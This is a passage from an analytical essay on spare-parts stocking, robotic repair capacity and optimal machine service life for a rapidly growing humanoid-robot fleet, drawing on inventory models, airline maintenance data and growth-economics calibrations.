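This saving depends on failures being independent. *METRIC* (Sherbrooke, 1966) estimated from Air Force records that the variance of demand for parts was 1.5 to 2 times its average, while in a Poisson distribution the two are equal. If the variance is twice the average, the small fleet's buffer rises from 28 to 40 percent of the pipeline.

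### Where to keep them

If a fleet spread over ten sites kept separate stocks at each, every site would have five gearboxes in its pipeline and need a buffer of about 4.5. The ten buffers would total 45 gearboxes, compared with 14 for a single central depot. With a central depot, however, robots have to wait for delivery.

Sherbrooke's model, which he published in a journal in 1968, finds the best compromise for parts that workshops can repair. A site repairs some failed parts itself and sends the rest to the depot, which ships back a working one if it has any. The average time to replace a part at a site is

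*T* = *rA* + (1 − *r*)(*O* + *W*)

Here *r* is the share of failures that the site can repair, *A* is its repair time, *O* is the shipping time from the depot and *W* is the average delay when the depot has run out. More stock at the depot shortens *W* for every site. The model uses *T* and the failure rate to calculate how many machines will be waiting on average.

It then adds spares one at a time, each at the site where it reduces waiting the most, and repeats this for different depot stocks to find the best split between the depot and the sites. To choose between types of part, it compares the reduction in waiting per dollar. A $1,000 sensor that gets 0.2 robots back to work on average is a better purchase than a $10,000 gearbox that gets one back.

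Sherbrooke warned against maximizing the share of requests that sites can fill immediately. Doing so puts nearly all the stock at the sites, and when a site runs out of a part, a robot that needs it waits a very long time.

*Operations & Supply Chain Management* points out that METRIC, a spare-parts model, assumes unlimited repair capacity. That is a poor assumption for a fleet that grows faster than its workshops. According to *Dedicated maintenance and repair shop control for spare parts networks* (2023), a later version that accounts for busy workshops estimates the spares needed much more accurately. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) notes that most such models also treat the warehouse network as fixed. A growing fleet would have to keep adding to that network.

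### Ordering for robots that don't exist yet

Parts ordered today will serve a larger fleet when they arrive. At *g* = 0.65, the fleet is 1.4 times as large after six months and 1.9 times as large after a year. The target stock has to cover the failures expected before a new order arrives. With growth, the expected number is *λ*(e^(*gT*) − 1)/*g* instead of *λT*. The table applies this formula to the 1,000 robots, which now have 100 gearbox failures a year.

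| Replenishment time | Fleet size when parts arrive | Target stock without growth | Target stock at *g* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 14 | 14 |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 64 | 74 |
| 1 year | 1.9 times | 120 | 165 |
| 2 years | 3.7 times | 228 | 451 |

Growth barely matters if parts arrive within a month, but it doubles the target if they take two years.

An owner who orders one part per failure and never raises the stock target will run short as the fleet grows. If the target stays at 64 while the fleet doubles, about 85 gearboxes will be on order and 21 of the 2,000 robots, or 1 percent, will be waiting for one. If each robot has 30 joints with gearboxes of different designs, all equally short, more than a quarter of the fleet will be missing at least one gearbox.

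Parts makers have to plan even further ahead, because they also need to build factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If a gearbox factory takes as long to build, a Western maker has to size it for a fleet nearly four times as large as today's.

Stocking spares for expected growth is expensive if the fleet doesn't grow. With a one-year replenishment time, an owner who expected 65 percent growth and got none would have 45 gearboxes too many. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 1999 report that the US Defense Department held 60 percent more spares than it needed. There was no demand for 18 percent of its parts, worth $1.5 billion.

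Changing demand also makes the buffer harder to set. *On non-negative auto-correlated integer demand processes* (2023) tested stocking rules for parts that sell in small numbers and found that an established method underestimated the chance of very high demand when demand shifted a lot and replenishment was slow.

### New designs and many versions

A new design has no failure history, and engineers' guesses are a poor substitute. Sherbrooke reproduced a comparison of expected and actual demand for 12 groups of parts on Air Force aircraft and missiles. For the airframe of the F-105, a fighter-bomber, planners expected 74 demands per 1,000 flying hours and got nine. For the F-106 interceptor they expected 182 and got 235, a fairly good estimate of the total. But the correlation between expected and actual demand for individual parts was 0.01, so the estimates were useless for deciding which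 parts to stock.

Uncertainty about the failure rate increases waiting for spares, even if the estimates are right on average. In Sherbrooke's example, an owner has two spares and expects one failure per replenishment period. If that rate is certain, an average of 0.10 machines are waiting. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average rises to 0.15.

The faster a fleet grows, the more robots it adds before anyone discovers a flaw. If a flaw shows up only after 18 months of work, a fleet growing at *g* = 0.65 will by then be 2.7 times as large, and robots built in the meantime will make up more than 60 percent of it. Those robots may all have the same flaw, in which case a stock of spare parts sized for independent failures will run out, however large the fleet is.

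Something similar happened to Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, the engine behind many of the groundings of young airliners. Contaminated metal in some of its disks forced airlines to remove engines for inspection. *Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026), by the consultancy Emerton, found that 648 aircraft with these engines, or 28 percent of the fleet, were in storage in March 2025. A good workshop should finish the inspection in 120 days, but some took up to 300. Even without the contamination, the engines needed workshop maintenance after 5,000 to 6,000 flights, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for mature engines.

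Frequent design changes make spares less interchangeable. If the 1,000 robots used ten versions of the gearbox in equal numbers, the buffer would rise from 28 to 89 percent of the pipeline, the same increase as for ten separate sites. With 100,000 robots, it would rise only from 2.8 to 8.9 percent. Frequent changes also discourage other suppliers. Emerton reports that independent firms are reluctant to develop alternative parts and repairs for the newest engines while the designs keep changing.

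### Spares or new robots

Every engine that Pratt & Whitney sends to an airline as a spare is one that Airbus cannot install on a new aircraft. Airbus's chief executive complained in February 2026 that Pratt & Whitney was putting engines already in service first, according to AIN (2026), and Airbus lowered its production target. The Air Current (2026) described the engine maker as facing competing demands from Airbus and from 72 airlines and other operators that need to keep their aircraft flying.

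Putting spares first makes sense when one component limits production. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, the gearboxes for heavily loaded joints. Six reducers can complete one new robot, if its other parts are available, or repair six broken robots that each need only one.

As the fleet grows, spares take more of a fixed supply of parts. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids, which is Denain and Rivière's estimate of the present production limit. If each reducer lasts ten years on average, a fleet of a million humanoids needs 600,000 a year as spares, which cuts the limit on new robots to 400,000. A fleet of five million would use the entire supply for repairs.

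Short-lived gears would bring that point much closer. Denain and Rivière's figures imply 12 strain wave gears per humanoid and world output of 12 million a year. If robots ran 150 hours a week and owners replaced every gear at its rated life of 10,000 hours, that output would maintain about 1.3 million humanoids and leave none for new robots. Many gears would outlast their rating, especially under light loads.

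The conflict eases if gearbox output keeps pace with the fleet. In a fleet that grows at *g* = 0.65, loses a tenth of its robots each year and replaces a tenth of its gearboxes, spares take 12 percent of gearbox production. In a fleet of constant size with the same loss and replacement rates, they take half. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect gearbox output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. That is too slow for a fleet that doubles every 13 months, but they think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times.

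Other components are less scarce. Factories now make enough servo motors for about 4.5 million humanoids a year, and enough motion controllers, the electronics that direct the motors, for about 3.75 million. They also make tens of billions of bearings a year, so ordinary bearings are unlikely to run short.

Owners can make a shortage worse by hoarding parts. IATA's *Soaring MRO Costs* (2025) puts airline inventories 60 percent above their 2021 level, as airlines adapt to slower repairs and deliveries. Orders swing more than actual use, which makes it harder for suppliers to judge how much capacity to build.

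### Shared modules, printed parts and stripped robots

Using one gearbox design in several joints avoids the extra buffer stock that separate versions require. If ten joints that each have 50 gearboxes in the pipeline share a design, their combined buffer falls from 141 gearboxes to 45. The shared gearbox has to be strong enough for the most heavily loaded joint, so it will be heavier and more expensive than the other joints need.

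Modules also let a site swap a whole arm in minutes and repair the failed one later. A spare arm costs more than a spare motor, so the owner has to decide how many of each to keep. *A Model for a Multi-Item, Multi-Echelon, Multi-Indenture Inventory System* extends METRIC to calculate stock levels for assemblies and their components together.

Sharing stock between owners has a similar effect, but IATA and Oliver Wyman's *Reviving the Commercial Aircraft Supply Chain* (2025) finds that airlines still make limited use of it, partly because they worry about who owns the parts and what condition they are in. A single operator of a large robot fleet wouldn't have the ownership problem.

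Printing parts when they are needed avoids storing them. IATA and Oliver Wyman assume that holding a part costs 30 percent of its value a year. At that rate, printing a part is cheaper than buying one and storing it for a year if the printed part costs less than 1.3 times the stored part's purchase price. In a fleet growing at *g* = 0.65, the resources in an idle spare could instead have grown 1.9-fold in a year, so printing would be worthwhile at up to 1.9 times the price.

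IATA and Oliver Wyman consider 3D printing well suited to small, urgent batches, but they give no measured costs or failure rates. Printing is less useful for the scarcest parts because its precision is limited. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, while metal printers typically achieve about a tenth of a millimetre. Printed metal can also contain small pores where cracks start. A printer could make brackets and housings, but printed gears would still need heat treatment and would have to be ground on the same kinds of machines as ordinary gears.

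Stripping broken robots can provide parts immediately. In the fleet of 2,000 robots with 30 gearbox designs in short supply, about 550 robots would be idle, most of them missing a single gearbox. Taking all the gearboxes from about 40 of them would get roughly 500 others back to work. Mechanics would have to remove and refit the parts without damaging them, and the stripped robots would still need new gearboxes.

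Retired robots are a less dependable source of spare parts in a young fleet. If a tenth of the fleet retires each year and half of the retired robots' gearboxes are reusable, those gearboxes meet half the demand for spares in the example. If instead every robot lasts exactly 12 years and the fleet doubles yearly, they meet about 0.1 percent. Airlines already have this problem because they are keeping in service old aircraft that dealers had expected to take apart.

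### How much capital spares tie up

Airline inventories give a rough guide. IATA and Oliver Wyman's figures imply spares worth up to $2.8 million for a wide-body aircraft and about $1.8 million for a narrow-body. If the aircraft cost $150 million and $50 million, as assumed earlier, the spares are worth up to 1.9 percent of the purchase price for a wide-body and about 3.7 percent for a narrow-body. An older IATA survey of 31 airlines found an average of $3.6 million per aircraft, or about 5 percent of an assumed average price of $70 million.

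In 2018, 30 airlines held $6.3 billion of spares and spent $8.02 billion on direct maintenance, according to IATA. If robot owners held spares in the same proportion to maintenance spending, running upkeep of 5 percent of the fleet's value a year would imply a stock of spares worth about 4 percent of the fleet.

The base-stock rule gives a similar range. If parts make up two-thirds of running upkeep, the fleet uses spares worth 3.3 percent of its value each year. At *g* = 0.65 and with buffers like those in the table, the stock and outstanding orders would be worth about 2.5 percent of the fleet's value if replenishment takes six months and 5.5 percent if it takes a year. These figures count parts on order at full price, although factories may not have finished them. A range of 2 to 6 percent therefore seems reasonable, with more for fleets that have many designs or slow suppliers.

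If spares are worth a fraction *k* of the fleet, every addition to the fleet has to come with *k* times its value in spares. With full reinvestment, growth becomes

*g* = (*a* − *m* − *δ*)/(1 + *k*)

Spares worth 5 percent of the fleet therefore lengthen the doubling time by 5 percent at any rate of production. With the usual upkeep, this adds about 19 days at *a* = 0.8 and four months at *a* = 0.25. Having too few spares can cause a much longer delay. If a tenth of the robots stood idle for lack of parts, doubling would take nearly two months longer at *a* = 0.8 and more than two years longer at *a* = 0.25.

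## Whether robots can do the repairing

Even in plants where robots do most of the production, a person nearly always has to fit a spare part such as a gearbox. In *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system* (Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues, 2025; original version 2017), researchers at a German institute for machine tools call this a "technology gap". They note that engineers have long worked on automating fault diagnosis but have no general method for getting robots to fix the fault. If that gap stays open, the number of technicians will limit the number of robots.

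### Why repair is harder than production

On a production line the same part arrives in the same place thousands of times a day, so engineers can build a fixture to hold it and program a robot to make a single movement. A mechanic's work changes with each fault. The Department of Energy's *Career Map* describes mechanics who use manuals, close observation and vibration analysis to find a problem, then fix it with hand tools, lathes, grinders or welding gear. They often need years of experience before they can diagnose everything they come across. Many machines are hard to reach, so mechanics work in stooped or cramped positions or on high ladders, according to Firsthand's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics*.

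Diagnosis and handling are hard to separate. When a bolt won't turn, it may be rusted, cross-threaded or just very tight, and a mechanic finds out partly by trying to turn it. Too much force snaps the bolt, and a ten-minute job then takes all afternoon.

Even a clean new bolt is hard for a robot to fasten. Factories automate bolting with fixtures and feeders that present every bolt in the same position. Without them, a robot has to find the hole and line the bolt up with its position and angle, and a small error can jam the bolt or damage the thread. People make mistakes too. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 67.6 percent of participants made an error while tightening five bolts with a calibrated wrench. A robot could therefore match a mechanic without being perfect, as long as it noticed its mistakes.

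Pagliara and colleagues leave much of the work of noticing problems to a person. Their robot arm tightens bolts on a pipe joint, and an operator approves each step. If something goes wrong, the operator takes over with a hand controller that lets them feel the forces on the arm. They tested this with misaligned parts, a wrong estimate of the bolt's position and a broken bolt driver. But they gave the robot the bolt's position instead of making it find the bolt with cameras, which removed one of the hardest parts of the job.

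### More machines, more mechanics

Automation has not yet reduced the number of mechanics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights* puts US employment in these three occupations at 538,300 in 2024. CareerPlanner, under the same title, gives 476,100 for 2016 and a forecast of 7 percent growth over ten years. Employment grew by 13 percent between 2016 and 2024.

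*Fastest growing occupations* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) projects that the number of industrial machinery mechanics will grow 18 percent by 2035. The bureau projects 3.5 percent growth for all jobs, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026).

Estimates of how exposed mechanics are to automation differ. Frey and Osborne gave industrial machinery mechanics a 67 percent chance of automation, according to AI Job Watch's *industrial machinery mechanics*. Mechanics score low on newer measures, which estimate how much AI software could speed up a job's tasks. CareerFitter's *Industrial Machinery Mechanic, Machinery Maintenance Worker, or Millwright* reports a score of 0.27 out of 1 on one such measure, compared with 0.36 for the median job, and a rating of "not exposed" from the International Labour Organization. These newer scores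 are of little use for predicting what happens once AI can control robots with capable hands.

The world's stock of robots doubled in six years, far faster than the number of American mechanics grew, so there are probably fewer technicians per robot than before. Rising employment therefore doesn't mean that each robot needs as much human attention as it used to.

The maintenance survey by Thomas and Weiss allows a rough estimate of how much machinery one mechanic looks after. Replacing the machinery in the industries they covered would have cost about $1.1 trillion to $2.1 trillion in 2016. Dividing by the 476,100 mechanics employed that year gives $2.3 million to $4.4 million per mechanic, equal in value to about 80 to 150 robots at $30,000 each. The true amount is probably higher, because some of those mechanics worked in industries outside the survey.

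### Repairs that machines already do

The simplest replacements are already automatic. Machining centres change their own cutting tools, and some mobile robots swap their own batteries. In both cases the part is designed to be removed, and it is always in the same place.

Elsewhere, maintenance robots mostly inspect rather than repair. *Maintenance automation* (2025) lists systems for power lines, sewers, bridges and process plants, most of them in places that people cannot easily reach. Where such robots made repairs, engineers had programmed the task and the path by hand. Companies also sell robots that restore the worn edges of wind-turbine blades. Even so, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) expects turbine maintenance to increase demand for human technicians, and projects that their number will grow by 30 percent by 2035.

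Nuclear and fusion research sites have gone furthest with robotic maintenance, because radiation keeps people out. In 1998 operators at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England, used remote-controlled arms to replace the divertor, which takes the exhaust from the hot fuel. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, uses a robot for radiation surveys in its tunnel and remote-controlled machines for many other jobs.

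A remote-controlled repair still takes a technician's time, but it removes the flight to Monterrey. It also produces training data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who set test tasks for humanoids said he had expected inserting a key to require a sense of force. But robots learned to do it from camera images alone, after people had guided them through the task hundreds of times.

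A large fleet of identical robots would quickly supply those hundreds of examples. If a fault strikes one robot in 10,000 each year, it may never occur in a workshop with 1,000 robots, but it would occur about 1,000 times a year in a fleet of ten million. Repairs that look unique in today's factories, which mix old and new equipment, would become routine.

### What general-purpose robots could do in late 2026

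In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new model for controlling robots, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable of its kind. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid running the company's models picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, but the company did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

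Changing a light bulb is a better comparison for repair than packing brackets, which is closer to production. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous Gemini model, using a five-fingered hand, unscrewed a bulb in 92 percent of attempts but installed one in only 36 percent. If the two steps are independent, it would complete the swap about a third of the time.

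Most repairs have many steps. A robot that completes each step 96 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes would finish a 20-step repair in 44 percent of attempts. To finish 90 percent, it would need 99.5 percent reliability at each step. Being able to undo a mistake and try again therefore helps more than a few extra points of accuracy.

General language models can also drive robots, with very uneven results. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model five practice attempts at ten simulated tasks, then tested it in new rooms with only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt to fit a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry stayed in the washing machine. Repair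 often involves the same reaching into confined spaces and handling of limp material, such as when a mechanic threads a cable through a robot's arm.

These results are improving very quickly. On 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for its predecessor two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The model also unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks and finds that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Precision tasks improved sharply in that period, after a year without measurable progress. Most real-robot tasks remain unsolved and the robots are still slow, but at this pace today's failure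 rates are a poor guide to how a fleet of millions would perform several years from now.

### The ceiling if people do the repairs

Suppose a million technicians each work 1,800 hours a year and each robot needs 20 hours of human repair a year. These figures are illustrative, though 20 hours is in line with the estimate of 80 to 150 robots per mechanic. Each technician can then maintain 90 robots, and the million technicians can keep 90 million running.

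Until the fleet nears that size, the need for human repair doesn't slow its growth. At the US median pay of $63,510, a technician costs about $700 a year per robot, or 2.4 percent of a $30,000 robot's price. Once the fleet reaches that size, growth stops because no one has time to repair more robots. After that, the fleet can grow only as fast as the repair workforce. If that workforce grew at the 18 percent per decade projected for American mechanics, the fleet would take 42 years to double.

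The ceiling rises as robots take over some of the repair hours. The table shows how long a fleet takes to reach the ceiling if it starts at one million robots and doubles every 12.8 months.

| Repair hours done by robots | Largest fleet | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 million | 6.9 years |
| 50% | 180 million | 8.0 years |
| 90% | 900 million | 10.5 years |
| 99% | 9 billion | 14.0 years |

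Training ten times as many technicians has the same effect as automating 90 percent of the hours, and delays reaching the ceiling by three and a half years. People who lost other jobs to robots could provide many of those technicians, and AI could guide them through unfamiliar repairs. But automating the repair of 90 percent of faults may save less than 90 percent of the hours, since robots would probably learn the easy repairs first. If the remaining tenth of faults took 30 percent of the hours, the ceiling would be 300 million robots instead of 900 million.

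The calculation so far leaves out the factories behind the robots. In Binder's economy, other machinery is worth about 12 times as much as the robots, so there is $360,000 of lathes, cranes and furnaces for each $30,000 robot. If one technician can maintain $2.3 million to $4.4 million of equipment, a million technicians can maintain only about 6 million to 11 million robots along with their factories. The fleet would reach that size in three to four years. Robots that can repair each other but not the factory machinery would therefore raise this limit only slightly.

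Robots could take over repair even if they were much slower than people, provided they could finish the job without a person's help. Looking after one robot and its share of the factories would take a human mechanic roughly 160 to 310 hours a year. If robots run 150 hours a week and repair at human speed, this work would occupy 2 to 4 percent of the fleet's time. At a fifth of that speed, it would occupy 10 to 20 percent. Even then, a quarter more robots would make up for the lost time. Robots are only 1.4 percent of output in Binder's economy, so the extra ones would cost about 0.4 percent of output.

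### Swapping sealed modules

Engineers can also make repair easier by redesigning the robot. If a robot's elbow is a sealed unit with one connector and a standard latch, the repairer only needs to know that the elbow has failed, not why. Every elbow comes off the same way, so replacing one becomes as repetitive as production work.

Designers of research plants already plan for maintenance by robots. CERN had to adapt its maintenance procedures to robots after building its machines, but the designers of ITER, the large fusion reactor under construction in France, planned for remote handling from the start and gave components interfaces for robots. Even a small design change can help. Pagliara and colleagues describe pipe clamps that keep their own nut in place, so a robot doesn't need a second arm to hold it.

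Once a failed elbow module has been swapped out, a workshop can rebuild it on a bench with good light, proper fixtures and test equipment, which is far easier than working inside a machine. The swap also removes the time pressure. But a person or robot still has to open the seal, find the worn part and deal with any seized screws.

Scrapping the module instead saves labour but uses more parts. Suppose a $30,000 robot has two $4,000 arms, each with seven $500 joints, and each joint fails once in ten years on average. The two arms then have 1.4 joint failures a year. The table shows what this costs in a fleet where *a* = 0.8, a tenth of the robots wear out each year, and all other running upkeep takes 5 percent.

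| What happens after a joint fails | Yearly cost, share of robot's price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Replace and scrap the joint | 2.3% | 13.3 months |
| Swap the arm and rebuild it for $1,000 | 4.7% | 13.8 months |
| Swap and scrap the whole arm | 18.7% | 18.0 months |

Larger modules are easier to swap, but scrapping one throws away more working parts. In this example, the fleet takes nearly five months longer to double if it scraps whole arms than if it replaces single joints. A fleet that had run out of technicians might still do better to scrap arms, since it would otherwise stop growing. At *a* = 0.25, however, scrapping arms would make the fleet shrink.

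Furnace linings, pipelines, factory roofs and most existing machinery can't easily be separated into modules. But after the stock of machinery has doubled three times, what exists now would be at most an eighth of it, and designers could have planned all the rest for robots to repair.

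## Cheaper machines with shorter lives

Designers can choose how long a machine lasts as well as how easily robots can repair it. Thicker bearings, heavier frames and better coatings add years of service but also add cost. An economy that doubles every year grows more than a billion-fold during the life of a 30-year machine, so for most of that time the machine is a negligible part of the stock of machines. If each year's work is weighted by the machine's share of that stock, half of the total comes in the first year and 97 percent in the first five.

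Binder concludes that such an economy would build less durable equipment and replace it more often. Forethought's podcast interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, covers the case for cheap, disposable infrastructure.

### The best service life

Fisher, in *The theory of interest*, compared a durable house with one that needs replacing after 50 years. The durable house is cheaper only if its extra cost is less than the present value of that replacement. If the replacement costs $300,000, its present value is about $25,000 at 5 percent interest and far less than a cent at 70 percent.

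The Swedish economist Gustaf Åkerman studied how the interest rate affects the useful life of capital, and Wicksell analysed the problem mathematically in his lectures. Brems (1988), in *Capital Deepening and the Rate of Interest*, simulated their model and found that a lower interest rate always lengthens the best useful life. When owners reinvest everything a fleet produces, the fleet's growth rate takes the place of the interest rate, because whatever they spend on durability could have gone into machines that build more machines. If the fleet doubles every year, a replacement five years from now costs 1/32 as much in today's resources, so a ten-year machine is a better buy than a five-year one only if it costs at most 3 percent more.

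To find the best life, suppose the cost of a machine rises with its service life as *L*^α. If α is 0.3, a machine that lasts twice as long costs 23 percent more. Spread over its life, with later years discounted at the growth rate *g*, the machine's yearly cost is proportional to

*gL*^α/(1 − e^(−*gL*))

A longer life raises the purchase price but spreads it over more years. Setting the derivative with respect to *L* to zero gives the life at which the two effects balance:

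α = *gL*/(e^(*gL*) − 1)

For any α below 1, this fixes the product *gL*, so the best life is inversely proportional to the growth rate. If α is 0.3, *gL* is 2.07, which gives 41 years at 5 percent growth and about three years at 70 percent.

| α | Extra cost of doubling the life | Best life at 5% growth | Best life at 20% growth | Best life at 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 72 years | 18 years | 5.2 years |
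| 0.3 | 23% | 41 years | 10 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.5 | 41% | 25 years | 6.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.7 | 62% | 14 years | 3.4 years | 1.0 year |

These lives apply if every machine lasts exactly *L* years. If machines instead fail at a constant rate, the best average life is (1 − α)/(α*g*), which is 3.3 years when growth *g* is 70 percent a year and α is 0.3.

Designers only need to get close to the best machine life. With 70 percent growth and α at 0.3, any life between two and five years keeps the cost within 6 percent of the minimum. A 12-year machine costs a third more per year than a three-year one, and a 41-year machine costs nearly twice as much.

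Cheaper machines also make the fleet grow faster, which shortens the best life further. The next table starts from 12-year machines and applies α = 0.3 to the fast and slow fleets used throughout, with 5 percent running upkeep. It assumes that changing a machine's life doesn't change its output or running upkeep.

| Service life | Price, relative to a 12-year machine | Doubling time, fast fleet (*a* = 0.8) | Doubling time, slow fleet (*a* = 0.25) |
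|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 123% | 13.7 months | 4.4 years |
| 12 years | 100% | 11.1 months | 3.9 years |
| 6 years | 81% | 9.0 months | 5.0 years |
| 3 years | 66% | 7.6 months | Fleet shrinks |
| 1.5 years | 54% | 7.2 months | Fleet shrinks |

The best machine life is a little under two years for the fast fleet and almost exactly 12 years for the slow fleet. In the slow fleet, three-year machines would wear out before each had built one successor, even at two-thirds of the price. Short lives therefore help only an economy that already reproduces quickly, and owners who adopted them too early could stop their fleet from growing.

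### Binder's durability model

Growth models usually treat the depreciation rate as given. *Destructive Growth*, a working paper, notes that they often overlook the choice of how durable to make capital. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* series (2026), Binder assumes that designers can reduce the capital needed per unit of output if they accept faster wear.

Suppose a redesign divides the capital a factory needs by *x*. For every dollar of the original capital, the yearly cost becomes

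*i*/*x* + *δx*^γ

where *i* is the interest rate. The first term is the cost of tying up money in equipment, which falls as the equipment gets cheaper. The second is the cost of replacing what wears out, which rises. The exponent γ sets how steeply it rises.

Binder has no direct measurements of γ, so he infers it from the depreciation rates in the US national accounts. He assumes that firms have already chosen the cheapest designs for today's interest rate of about 5 percent, which implies that γ equals *i*/*δ*. A factory building that loses 3.1 percent of its value a year has a γ of 1.6, and a machine tool that loses 14 percent has a γ of 0.36. Making each 10 percent cheaper would raise yearly replacement costs by 18 percent for the building but only 4 percent for the machine tool.

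The reasoning is that firms could borrow at 5 percent to buy longer-lasting machine tools, yet they accept losing 14 percent a year, so extra durability must be expensive. In the earlier formula, the calibration makes α equal to *δ*/(*δ* + *i*), or 0.38 for the building and 0.74 for the machine tool.

If the curve held for all designs, however different from today's, the best machine tools for an economy growing by 70 percent a year would cost a seventh as much and last six months on average. Binder considers results like this very unrealistic, because the calibration gives the slope of the curve only near existing designs, so he uses two restricted cases instead.

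In the first, all capital becomes about 10 percent cheaper, an estimate he thinks is probably conservative. If machines in the example fleet cost 10 percent less and wore out faster, as his curve predicts, the doubling time would fall from 12.8 to 11.6 months for the fast fleet and from 6.9 to 6.6 years for the slow one.

In the second case, each type of capital has its own engineering limit. The limits are highest for broadcasting and wireless equipment, which can become 1.6 times cheaper, and computers, which can become 1.5 times cheaper. Power lines, communication structures, aircraft and ships can change very little. Together, the changes would add at most 0.17 to a yearly growth rate of 0.68, cutting the doubling time from 12.2 to 9.8 months. The full calculation gives a slightly smaller increase, because construction delays reduce growth more when the economy grows faster.

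About half of the gain comes from factories and other business buildings, and nearly a third from machinery and road vehicles. Broadcasting equipment and computers add almost nothing because they are a small part of the capital stock.

Binder also combines durability with three other changes: removing offices and other things that only human workers need, running every plant closer to the standard of the best, and using more robot labour in place of other capital. Growth then reaches 1.28 a year with his central durability setting, which doubles the economy in 6.5 months, and 1.41 with the engineering limits, which doubles it in 5.9 months. The choice between the two durability settings affects growth much less than the other three changes do.

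The engineering limits are the weakest part of the model. Binder states that they are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For each type of capital, Claude listed the main components, judged which ones had room for redesign and picked a single number. No measurements of real equipment made cheaper in this way support the estimates. Binder considers the total more reliable than the individual limits because most types of capital have a core that can't change much. That protects against a wildly excessive total, but if the estimates all tend to overstate what designers could remove, the errors would not average out.

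The calibration also treats the obsolescence in official depreciation as wear, although sturdier construction does not prevent it. If half of a machine tool's 14 percent depreciation were obsolescence, its α would be 0.37 instead of 0.74. Halving its life would then reduce its cost by 23 percent instead of 40 percent.

### Does a shorter life make a machine cheaper?

Bearings give one physical estimate of α. Because a ball bearing's life rises with the cube of its load rating, a bearing that needs to last half as long can have a 21 percent lower rating. If its price were proportional to the rating, α would be a third. If price were instead proportional to weight, which rises faster than the rating, α would be closer to a half. The saving applies only to parts whose size depends on fatigue.

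*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* contains Binder's most detailed design for a short life, a solar power system that replaces the usual 25-year panel with a plastic film that lasts one year. Robots would roll the film out over the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with roughly 10 kilograms for an ordinary glass-covered panel, which needs most of its mass to survive decades outdoors. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Today's silicon panels take about a year.

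Part of that improvement comes from new materials rather than shorter life. The film uses perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers have not yet deployed at scale in the form the design needs. The savings from giving up durability are also limited. Even in a panel meant to last only a year, the plastic sheets and coatings that hold it together and keep out water, scratches and ultraviolet light account for more than three-quarters of the energy used to make it, while the layers that absorb sunlight account for 7 percent.

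Even a one-year life can be hard to achieve. The system's batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have demonstrated for only hundreds of hours, and a year has 8,760. If the catalyst fails, simpler ones would work, but the batteries would return about 50 percent of the energy put into them instead of 55.

In the same analysis, the factories that supply the solar power system are each designed to last one year. The analysis compares them with today's industry by dividing the energy used to build a plant by the energy that goes into its production each year. By this measure, a one-year aluminium smelter needs 2.4 times less capital than the present industry, a copper smelter 3.4 times less, a chip factory 1.6 times less and a plant that makes transmission towers 1.1 times less. Two kinds of plant need more capital than their present-day equivalents.

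If today's smelting equipment lasts 27 years, the official US figure for machinery in primary metals, the two smelters imply an α of about 0.27 to 0.37. That agrees well with the estimate from bearings, but it is weak evidence because these designs also came from an AI model, nobody has built them, and the plants differ from existing ones in more than service life. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, lives shorter than a year would bring little further gain.

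Prices of real robots don't isolate the cost of durability either. Binder notes that Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for around $13,500, less than half the $30,000 he assumes for a robot. Suppose the G1 lasted five years and the $30,000 robot lasted 12. If the shorter life explained the whole price difference, α would be about 0.9. But the G1 is only the size of a child, so much of the saving probably comes from smaller motors and less material. With α at 0.3, cutting a robot's life from 12 years to five would lower its price by 23 percent.

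Power tools have the same problem. If a $60 drill lasted 50 hours and a $240 one lasted 1,000, their prices would suggest an α of 0.46. But the expensive drill is usually also more powerful and accurate, so only part of the extra $180 pays for the longer life.

The first owners of humanoids might accept shorter-lived robots even if they were only slightly cheaper. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If it broke down for good after six months, it would still have saved its owner four times its price. Once robots are common, though, human wages no longer set the value of their work, and a robot may take more than a year to produce goods worth as much as itself.

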